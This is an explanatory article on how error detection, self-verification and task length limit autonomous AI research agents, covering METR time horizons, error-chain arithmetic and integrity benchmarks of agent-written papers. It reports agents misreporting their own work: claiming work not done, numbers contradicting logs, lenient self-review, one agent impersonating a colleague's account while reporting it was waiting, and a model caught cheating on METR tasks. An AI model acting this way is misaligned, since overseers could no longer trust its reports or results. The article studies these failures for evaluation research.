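# Error detection and self-verification versus task length in autonomous AI research

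## What do task length and error detection mean for a research agent?

A research agent is an AI model that plans a study, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes up the results with little or no human help. The model repeatedly issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. Software called the harness runs this loop and provides the model's tools and memory. AI companies now use such agents in their own research. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build a full automated researcher by March 2028.

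People disagree about what separates an intern-level research agent from a researcher-level one. Many forecasts use the length of task an agent can finish as the main measure of the gap. Others think agents mainly lack the ability to notice that a result is wrong and recover from it.

### One small project

OpenAI classifies the work it gives to agents using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI. 龙's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's announcement, lists the scheme's six categories: deciding what to do, designing the study, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Agents did more work in all six categories between January and August 2026, but decisions about what to do, and whether to continue or stop, remained a very small share of their output.

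Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether removing near-duplicate documents from training text makes a small language model better at answering science questions. The agent first reads earlier work to make the question more precise. In doing so, it may mistake a finding about very large models for one about small models, and base the whole study on that error.

The agent then designs a comparison between a model trained on the full text and one trained on the thinned text. If the thinning removes a third of the documents and both models train for the same number of steps, the second model trains on each remaining document one and a half times as often. A difference in score could then come from the repetition. The agent may also train each model only once, although chance differences between training runs can be larger than the effect it is looking for.

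The agent then writes a script that finds duplicates by comparing the opening lines of each document. Thousands of unrelated articles from one website share a header, so the script deletes them. During training, a machine fails overnight, and the harness restarts the run from a saved model that belongs to an older experiment. In the analysis, the agent may wrongly compare the best score that the model trained on the deduplicated data reached at any point in training with the other model's final score. In the paper, it may report averages over three runs when it did only one.

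None of these errors stops the work. A crash produces a message that the agent reads at its next step, but a silent error lets the run finish with a result that looks normal. The faulty script from the building stage then determines the number in the abstract, and longer projects have more chances for such errors to occur.

Error detection means noticing that a step, a piece of code or a result is wrong. Self-verification means that the agent checks its own work, rather than another system or a person checking it. In the example, reading fifty of the deleted documents would have exposed the bug, but the agent would have had to think this worth doing while everything looked fine. After detecting an error, the agent should recover, either by repairing the script and repeating the runs or by giving up the approach. Coherence means keeping to the goal, the plan and the instructions over a long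 run, and remembering earlier work. An agent that spent its third day polishing the duplicate finder and never returned to the science questions would have lost coherence even if every line of its code were correct.

### How METR measures task length

The standard measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measures a task's length by how long skilled humans take to complete it. The paper introduced the time horizon, which is the task length at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

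The researchers assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and security. One very short task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. One of the harder tasks, which takes eight hours, is to write custom graphics-chip code that speeds up a program that simulates trades. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, and estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had none. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

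From these scores Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for each agent:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. Both h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

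Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. An agent on that curve with a 50% horizon of ten hours succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks.

An agent's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean ten hours of unattended work. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

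Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling about every 207 days. The best models then began to exceed what the tasks could measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned on its page that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June, depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated the runs in which it caught the model cheating.

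In METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming more difficult to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. The writer Ramez Naam, a critic, gives a recent figure for the best models in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which is 26.7 hours at 80% success as of 1 September. This is an estimate, converted into METR's units from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks.

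The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people differ from one another. However, doublings may not be equally difficult at every point on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

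### What the tasks leave out

METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, have success criteria that a program can check, and suit a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. Most work that takes people months requires collaboration, but one of the paper's main authors later clarified that no task in the suite involved any back-and-forth with a human. The author also warned that people cannot necessarily hand over every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon. When reliability is critical and results are hard to verify, a task may need a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths.

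Readers have often ignored such cautions. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who take the chart as proof that general AI is close and worriers who take it as evidence of coming catastrophe. However, the chart does not measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover.

How much the omissions matter depends on how well agents perform outside the suite. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study passed 30% on the messier half of the longer tasks, which most resembled real work. Those models are now old, and Kwa and colleagues found that success rose at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. Newer evidence comes from inside companies. OpenAI published its second report on its own research, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026)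 reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Naam calculates that the benchmarks imply a horizon at 80% success that is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times Google's.

Naam's other ratios put OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes. If that figure and the 46% describe similar models, success falls much more gradually with task length on real work than in METR's suite, and agents often fail even on short tasks. Part of the explanation may be that some of the tasks are impossible, which Naam lists among the objections. If nobody can do a fifth of the tasks employees assign, no agent's success rate can exceed 80% at any length. Still, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

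### The horizon view and the detection view

On the horizon view, completing longer tasks is the key step towards automating AI research. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the results carried over to real work, AI would then be "capable of automating many software tasks that currently take humans a month". The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, bases its forecasts on the horizon's growth. Those forecasts are fragile because, according to METR's clarification, changing a single parameter, which governs how fast the doublings speed up, can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

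The view has a good record. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, and models reached half that within weeks. Its defenders can also argue that the horizon already includes error handling, since an agent that never noticed its mistakes would not finish a twelve-hour task. Kwa and colleagues credit part of the growth to a better "ability to adapt to mistakes". GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 sampled failed runs, and the later model o1 did so in 2 of 32.

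The detection view starts from work that no program can score. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that agents can complete much longer tasks when the results are easy to check. Naam argues that "real world work is far messier with far shorter timeframes" than the forecasts assume. METR's findings tend to support this view. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, although the newest models had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. At OpenAI, people still "judge which ideas and results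 to pursue".

This evidence supports the detection view only indirectly. Weak results on open-ended work could equally come from a poor choice of problems or from missing context. One finding points the other way. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Watching a training run is a kind of error detection, and the agents do it better than they write complex code. But it is easier for an agent to spot trouble in a run it was told to watch than to doubt its own result when that result looks fine.

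The better argument for the detection view is that a time horizon doesn't measure whether an agent can identify its own failures. Two agents could have the same 50% horizon of ten hours, and identical METR curves, even if one reported which of its ten-hour projects had failed and the other reported them all as successes. A laboratory could rerun the first agent's failures, but it would have to check all of the second agent's projects, and in research checking may take as long as the work itself.

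Under the stronger of two versions of the detection view, coherence no longer limits agents at all, and they fail on long projects because they miss errors or do not repair them. If this is right, an agent with an outside alarm that flagged every mistake as it happened should finish work of any length, as long as each step is within its ability. Runs in which the agent made no unnoticed error but still dropped the goal, forgot an early instruction or redid finished work would count against the strong version. A modest number of clear cases would be enough to reject it, while a successful long run supports it only up to the length tested.

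Testing the weak version, that detection is the larger of two limits, requires a comparison. Researchers could give agents the same long projects with either notes that restate the goal and the plan at every step or a reliable error alarm. If the alarm lengthened the horizon more than the notes did, that would support the weak version, and the reverse result would count against it. An easier test is to read the full records of failed runs and find where each project went wrong, though Kwa and colleagues' sample shows how hard it is to sort failures by cause. Half of o1's failures, 16 of 32, were classified as premature abandonment, which could mean that the agent wrongly judged the task finished or that it had lost track of the plan. Some failures would fit neither explanation, because the agent detects the error and keeps track of the goal but cannot do the step.

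## How do unnoticed errors limit the length of work an agent can finish?

Simple arithmetic connects the horizon view and the detection view. If a project is a chain of steps in which one uncorrected error spoils the result, as the faulty duplicate finder did in the earlier example, then the length of work an agent can finish depends on how often it makes errors, notices them, and repairs the ones it notices.

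### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the other steps, and never corrects anything. A run of n steps is free of error with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to one half gives the 50% length:

n50 = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − e)) ≈ 0.69 / e

An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without one, and about a 0.1% chance of completing 690.

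*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to show how fast the length grows as accuracy approaches 100%. Raising accuracy per step from 98% to 99% doubles the 50% length from 34 steps to 69. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases the length to 693 steps, although accuracy on single steps rises by less than one percentage point. Time horizons can therefore keep doubling while scores on short tasks barely rise.

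Now let the agent check its work. It notices an error with probability d, and repairs a noticed error with probability r. An error survives if the agent misses it or fails to repair it, so the rate of surviving errors is e(1 − dr) per step, and

n50 ≈ 0.69 / (e(1 − dr))

Checking multiplies the length by 1/(1 − dr).

| Errors per step (e) | Share noticed (d) | Share of those repaired (r) | 50% length in steps |
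|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | – | 69 |
| 0.5% | 0 | – | 138 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 126 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 364 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.9 | 693 |
| 0.5% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 729 |

Good checking raises the length to 364 steps, compared with 138 from halving the error rate. But an agent that notices only half its errors gains slightly less than one that makes half as many. Most of the benefit comes as dr gets close to one, and current agents are still some way below that. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten command-line agents caught about 61% of their own wrong solutions on average. If that rate held for single steps, and r were 0.9, checking would multiply the length by only 2.2.

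Imperfect repair also limits how much better detection can help. With r = 0.9, one error in ten survives even perfect detection, so better detection can't multiply the length by more than 10. The strong version of the detection view, that perfect detection would let an agent finish work of any length, holds only if the detector also checks each repair and the agent can keep trying. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that with a perfect check on every step and unlimited fresh attempts, a run of n steps ends without errors. The expected work, measured in attempts, is n(1 + c)/(1 − e), where c is the work of one check relative to one attempt. If a check takes as much work as an attempt and e is 1%, the run takes about twice as much work as an unchecked one.

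### False alarms and late detection

Real checks also flag work that was right, and the agent may then break it. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, adds two quantities to the model: f, the chance that a check flags a correct step, and b, the chance that the needless correction does damage. The rate of surviving errors becomes

e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fb

and checking helps only if e·d·r is larger than (1 − e)·f·b. When 99 steps in 100 are correct, even rare false alarms matter. Take the agent with d = r = 0.9, which could manage 364 steps. If it also questions 2% of its correct steps and spoils a tenth of those, its 50% length drops to 178. If it questions 5% and spoils a fifth, the length drops to 58, and the agent would do better not to check at all.

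Dastidar measured some of these quantities in a commercial AI business analyst made by Dastidar's own company, Leni. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, a check that recalculated every formula caught about 20% of the failures, and the system fixed about 75% of what it caught. No false alarm did damage. In the model, these rates would lengthen a run by only 18%. The full system beat its underlying model by 11 percentage points, and the check accounted for 1.5 of them.

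The model also assumes that the agent catches every error immediately. Suppose instead that the agent runs a perfect check every L steps and, if the check fails, redoes the work since the previous one. The expected work is then n/(1 − e)^L steps. For a 300-step project with e = 1%, that is 303 steps if the agent checks after every step, 496 if it checks every 50 steps, and about 6,100 if it checks only at the end.

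Agents often detect errors late or not at all. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using a separate copy of Claude to read and annotate each run. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. These figures cannot be used to estimate d, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent caught its error and went on to succeed.

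Going back to an earlier state is also less useful than the formula implies. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Some errors also change things outside the agent. In one run they describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory would not have restored the account's name.

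*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that failure on long tasks is "not primarily a problem of error frequency", because agents seldom notice or recover from their first mistake. The paper calls this finding directional because it rests on smaller samples than the rest of the work. Even if the finding holds, it does not show that improving detection is better than reducing errors. In the model, a lower e and a higher dr both lengthen the run, and which is easier to achieve is a practical question.

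### The half-life reading of METR's data

Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially with length. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach a given length at 99% reliability roughly four years after reaching it at 50%.

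Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted the data about as well as METR's two-parameter curve. He took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. The last inference is weak, because an agent that promptly caught and repaired 90% of its errors would also fail at a constant rate, only a lower one. The shape of the curve therefore can't be used to tell how well agents recover.

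There were signs from the start that a constant failure rate did not fit the data well. Under a constant rate, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about a quarter, at 15 minutes against 59, and Kwa and colleagues found gaps at least as wide for other models. The people who attempted METR's tasks fit the pattern even less well. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which under a constant rate implies 0.4% at twelve hours, but their actual rate at twelve hours was above 20%. Ord's paper gives the implied rate as 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.

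Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. In this curve, the chance of success is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models failed less often overall, but their k had hardly changed.

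The difference matters most far from the 50% point. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. At a constant rate, it succeeds at a quarter of twenty-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon is about nine minutes. With k = 0.6, it succeeds at 35% of twenty-hour tasks, but its 99% horizon is half a minute. We cannot tell from the data which curve is right at these extremes. Ord notes that METR's curve fits about as well as the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer. Even the 80% figures are uncertain, because METR's curve has only two parameters. As one of the horizon paper's main authors has explained for METR, this means that better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's estimated 80% horizon.

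A falling failure rate would make long projects easier to finish, because an agent that got through the early stages would be increasingly likely to complete the rest. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that no curve of this kind can establish that the rate falls, because the apparent fall may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each. It succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks were alike, it would succeed at 7% of eight-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds at 29%, because it still completes many of the easier ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the first paper.

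Zhao gets around the problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, two successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on an equally difficult two-hour task, because both involve two hours of risk. If the rate falls during a task, the single long run is more likely to succeed, and if it rises, the two short runs are. Zhao applied this test to the tens of thousands of runs that METR has published in two releases. The data did not show a falling rate for any model. In the first release, they pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. In the second, they pointed to a rising rate for three of the five models that allowed the strictest comparison, but for none of the ten models in a broader comparison limited to tasks that people had been timed on.

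A study can fail to find a falling rate even if one exists. Zhao's rising rates may occur because errors compound as a run goes on, or because tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. Researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

Zhao cites Fithian's reanalysis, which found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded at the task or always failed it. If runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. This conflicts with any model that treats failure as bad luck along the way. An agent that fails a task would often fail it again, either because it can't do some step or because it makes the same mistake each time without noticing.

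### When errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues varied the length of a single task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, kept the total right for fewer than 15 turns in half its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, half its runs would have stayed correct for 69 turns.

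Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, which could have been because the model had more text to read or because that text contained its own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, but the largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, stayed nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers increased, accuracy fell further for every model, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow a record full of errors with more errors.

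Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, did not show the effect. The Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate on turn 100 when the entire history was wrong as when it was right. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, so they may have relied on those answers less rather than detected the errors in them. Explicit checking worked less well. When the researchers told models to re-verify the running total at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first but soon ran out of space for text. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

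Reasoning also let models do far more additions in one go. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered directly did no more than six. By the formula above, GPT-5's figure corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and newer ones should do better.

In the simple model, self-conditioning makes no difference because the first uncorrected error has already ruined the run. It matters in research, where many errors don't ruin the run. An unnoticed error then makes later ones more likely, and an agent that repairs an error but leaves the record of it in its context may not return to its earlier accuracy. It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning,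 but on such tasks it is often debatable whether a given step was wrong.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) removed the history altogether. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models working alone had failed beyond about six disks.

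The system gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each copy saw only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the resulting position. For every move, the system collected answers until one led all others by three votes. It discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because such replies were more often wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

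If each copy is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A copy that errs once in a thousand moves has a 50% chance of completing 693 moves alone without an error. If the winning move must lead by two votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, and the full puzzle succeeds about a third of the time. Requiring a lead of three reduces the error rate to one in a billion and raises the puzzle's success rate to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long runs remain practical. But the computation needed rises exponentially with the number of moves assigned to each copy, because long sequences of moves rarely match exactly.

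Voting detects errors when the copies disagree, so it works only if they make different mistakes. In a trial on 10,000 sampled moves, two independent runs had no errors in common. But a few moves in the full puzzle were much more error-prone than the rest, and one took 18 rounds to settle. Majority voting barely helped when Sinha and colleagues tried it, possibly because their voters all read the same lengthening history.

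This was possible because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the plan, each move had one right answer, and the system could compare answers by exact match. Research offers few of these conditions. Agents voting on the deduplication study might all accept the same unfair comparison between the two models, and the vote would then confirm the error. The unanimous failures in METR's data suggest that this would be common among copies of one agent.

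### Error handling inside the time horizon

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of time horizons to better adaptation to mistakes, greater reliability, stronger reasoning and more skilful use of tools. Their sample of failed runs does not show how much each factor contributed.

In this model, the time horizon depends only on e(1 − dr), so it already reflects error detection. An agent that errs on 1% of steps, notices 90% of its errors and repairs 90% of those has the same horizon as one that errs on 0.19% of steps and never checks its work. Better detection is therefore one way to get a longer horizon. The disagreement is about which of e, d and r now limits agents, and whether the d they achieve on METR's tasks carries over to research.

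An agent may notice fewer of its errors in research than in software work. Kwa and colleagues observed that agents struggled where there was no clear feedback. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and fixes 90% of the errors it notices. If failing tests help it notice 90% of its errors on a software task, it has a 50% chance of finishing 364 steps with no unfixed error. If it notices only 30% in a research project, where a wrong result looks much like a right one, that length falls to 95 steps, even though it makes errors at the same rate.

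Weaker error detection is unlikely to explain the whole gap between benchmarks and real work. Even if the agent lost all ability to detect errors in real work, it would have to have been catching and repairing 97% of its errors on the benchmarks to produce the 33-fold gap that Naam calculated for OpenAI. That is conceivable for code with thorough tests, but harder tasks and missing context probably account for part of the gap.

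### Where the model breaks down

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that agents' reliability falls faster with task length than it would if steps were independent, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors. But correlation alone would make reliability fall more slowly, because if errors cluster in certain runs while the average error rate stays the same, more of the other runs have none. A faster fall requires the error rate to rise during the run, as in self-conditioning, or later steps to be harder.

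The model also applies only where longer tasks have more steps that must all succeed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that the length of a video barely affects how well AI models answer questions about it, probably because a question about an hour of video needs no more steps than one about a minute. The number of steps can also grow during a run. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so long runs may result from errors as well as cause them.

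Research steps also differ in how much they affect the conclusion. In the deduplication study, a mislabelled axis leaves the conclusion intact, while a script that deletes the wrong documents overturns it. So e should count only the errors that change the conclusion, and d should be the chance of noticing those. An average detection rate over all errors can be misleading. Suppose 80% of an agent's serious errors cause a crash, which it always notices, and it notices a quarter of the silent ones. Its overall detection rate is 85%, but if it repairs everything it notices, every serious error that reaches the final paper is a silent one, and better handling of crashes would not remove any of them.

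## How often do research agents report results that their own records do not support?

Readers can find a silent error in a final paper only by comparing the paper with its code, logs and result files. Human researchers seldom publish all of these files, but agents leave them in their working directories. Several groups have used these files to count how often agents' papers don't match the work they describe.

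### Fifteen open research questions

Lee, Kim and colleagues (October 2026) ran the fullest test, a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*. They asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed the follow-ups to their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published the ideas, and they thought each would merit publication if carried out well.

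In some of the follow-ups, the agent must find a better method, such as one that reconstructs a function from fewer measurements. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. For these, the agent must decide which experiment would answer the question, and there is no reference answer for grading its result.

Lee and colleagues instead grade each paper against conditions that the scientists set beforehand. An AI model drafted the conditions, and the scientists made 112 edits. One draft asked for an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, for example, and the edited version specifies at least four. There are three conditions:

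- Integrity: the paper matches the work. Every number in it must trace to an entry in the logs, for instance.
- Completeness: the agent has handed in all the required text, code and records.
- Sufficiency: the work clears the scientist's bar for a successful follow-up.

The agents could read all the requirements before they started. They also received the original paper with its code and data, and had internet access and no time limit. For the six papers that needed GPUs, each agent had a machine with eight. Whenever an agent ended its session, the harness relaunched it to review its own submission, up to five times or until the agent judged the work complete. Median running times ranged from 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 19.5 hours for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

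GPT-6 Astra also served as the judge. It graded every submission four times, with access to the agent's files, and a criterion counted as met if it was met in at least three of the four gradings. Under strict grading, a paper passes a condition only if it meets every criterion. Lee and colleagues also report a looser grading, which requires 90% of the criteria.

### How many papers passed

None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Only three agents wrote any papers that passed it.

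| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Papers meeting all of them (of 15) | Papers meeting at least 90% (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 |

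Under strict grading, one unmet criterion fails the whole paper, so these results look worse than the results for individual criteria. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the published judgments and counted 2,376 integrity criteria, or about 18 per paper. The probabilities multiply as they do in a chain of steps, so an agent that met each criterion with a probability of 97.8%, independently of the others, would write a fully clean paper about 67% of the time. At 90%, it would do so 15% of the time. All three leading agents had more clean papers than independence would predict, because their failures cluster in certain papers. GPT-5.6 Sol had more papers pass than Claude Opus 5.5, although it met slightly fewer criteria.

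But strict grading does not explain most of the failures. Of the 135 papers, 104 still fail when the passing mark is lowered to 90% of the criteria, which allows one miss in a paper with 18. The six weaker agents missed between a third and almost half of the criteria, or six to eight in a typical paper.

### What the papers got wrong

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven categories, and a paper could fall into several. In 90 papers, the text did not match the code. In 85, a reported number contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68, the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Less often, agents used data during development that they should have held back for the final test (23 papers), drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21), or misreported the baseline's results (15). Agents presented a number typed into the code as an experimental result in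 only two papers.

Many of the discrepancies are small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give typical examples from the judge's notes. One agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 epochs (passes through the training data), but its logs show 320. Another reported ten repeated runs but had done nine. Other discrepancies are more serious. For example, one paper described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied. The integrity check does not weight discrepancies by their effect on the conclusion, so the 114 papers are those with at least one unsupported statement. It is unknown how many of them reach a false conclusion.

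Hand-labelled samples give a better guide to the numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took two samples of numerical results from 18 of the papers, looked for each result in the agent's files, and weighted the samples to represent all the results in those papers. In the first sample, the files did not support roughly 23% of the numbers as the paper described them, and in the second roughly 31%, although most of these values appeared elsewhere in the files.

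Each of these errors remained even after the harness sent the agent back to reassess its submission. In 58 of the 64 run records that Lee and colleagues read, the agent had checked its work too leniently.

### Newer models and longer runs

Integrity has improved quickly from one model to the next. Claude Opus 5 met 59.5% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4%. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the share of unmet criteria fell from 11.3% to 2.2%. The judge, which was also Astra, found no mismatches with the code and no contradicted numbers in Astra's 15 papers. A second judge, based on Claude Opus 5.5, was more lenient overall but also rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest in a sample of 30. The models Hong tried on Epoch's tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are newer than any of the nine.

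Astra reported its results accurately, but its papers still fell short of the scientists' standards. It met 83.6% of the criteria for completeness and sufficiency combined, and wrote the only complete paper of the 135. None of its papers was sufficient under strict grading, and four were sufficient under the 90% grading. Across all nine agents, 128 papers lacked required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation or a training log for every run. In 120 papers, the agent had not followed the required method or protocol, and 83 papers missed the scientific targets. Two of Claude Fable 5's papers would have ranked among the best on the science alone, because they met at least 90% of the sufficiency criteria, but none of its papers met 90% of the integrity criteria.

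Papers that passed the integrity check came from shorter runs than those that failed, with medians of 2.3 and 9.2 hours, because the slowest agents were also among the least reliable. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for differences between agents and tasks, run length made no measurable difference to whether a paper passed. Lee and colleagues found the same for the number of steps when comparing runs by the same agent.

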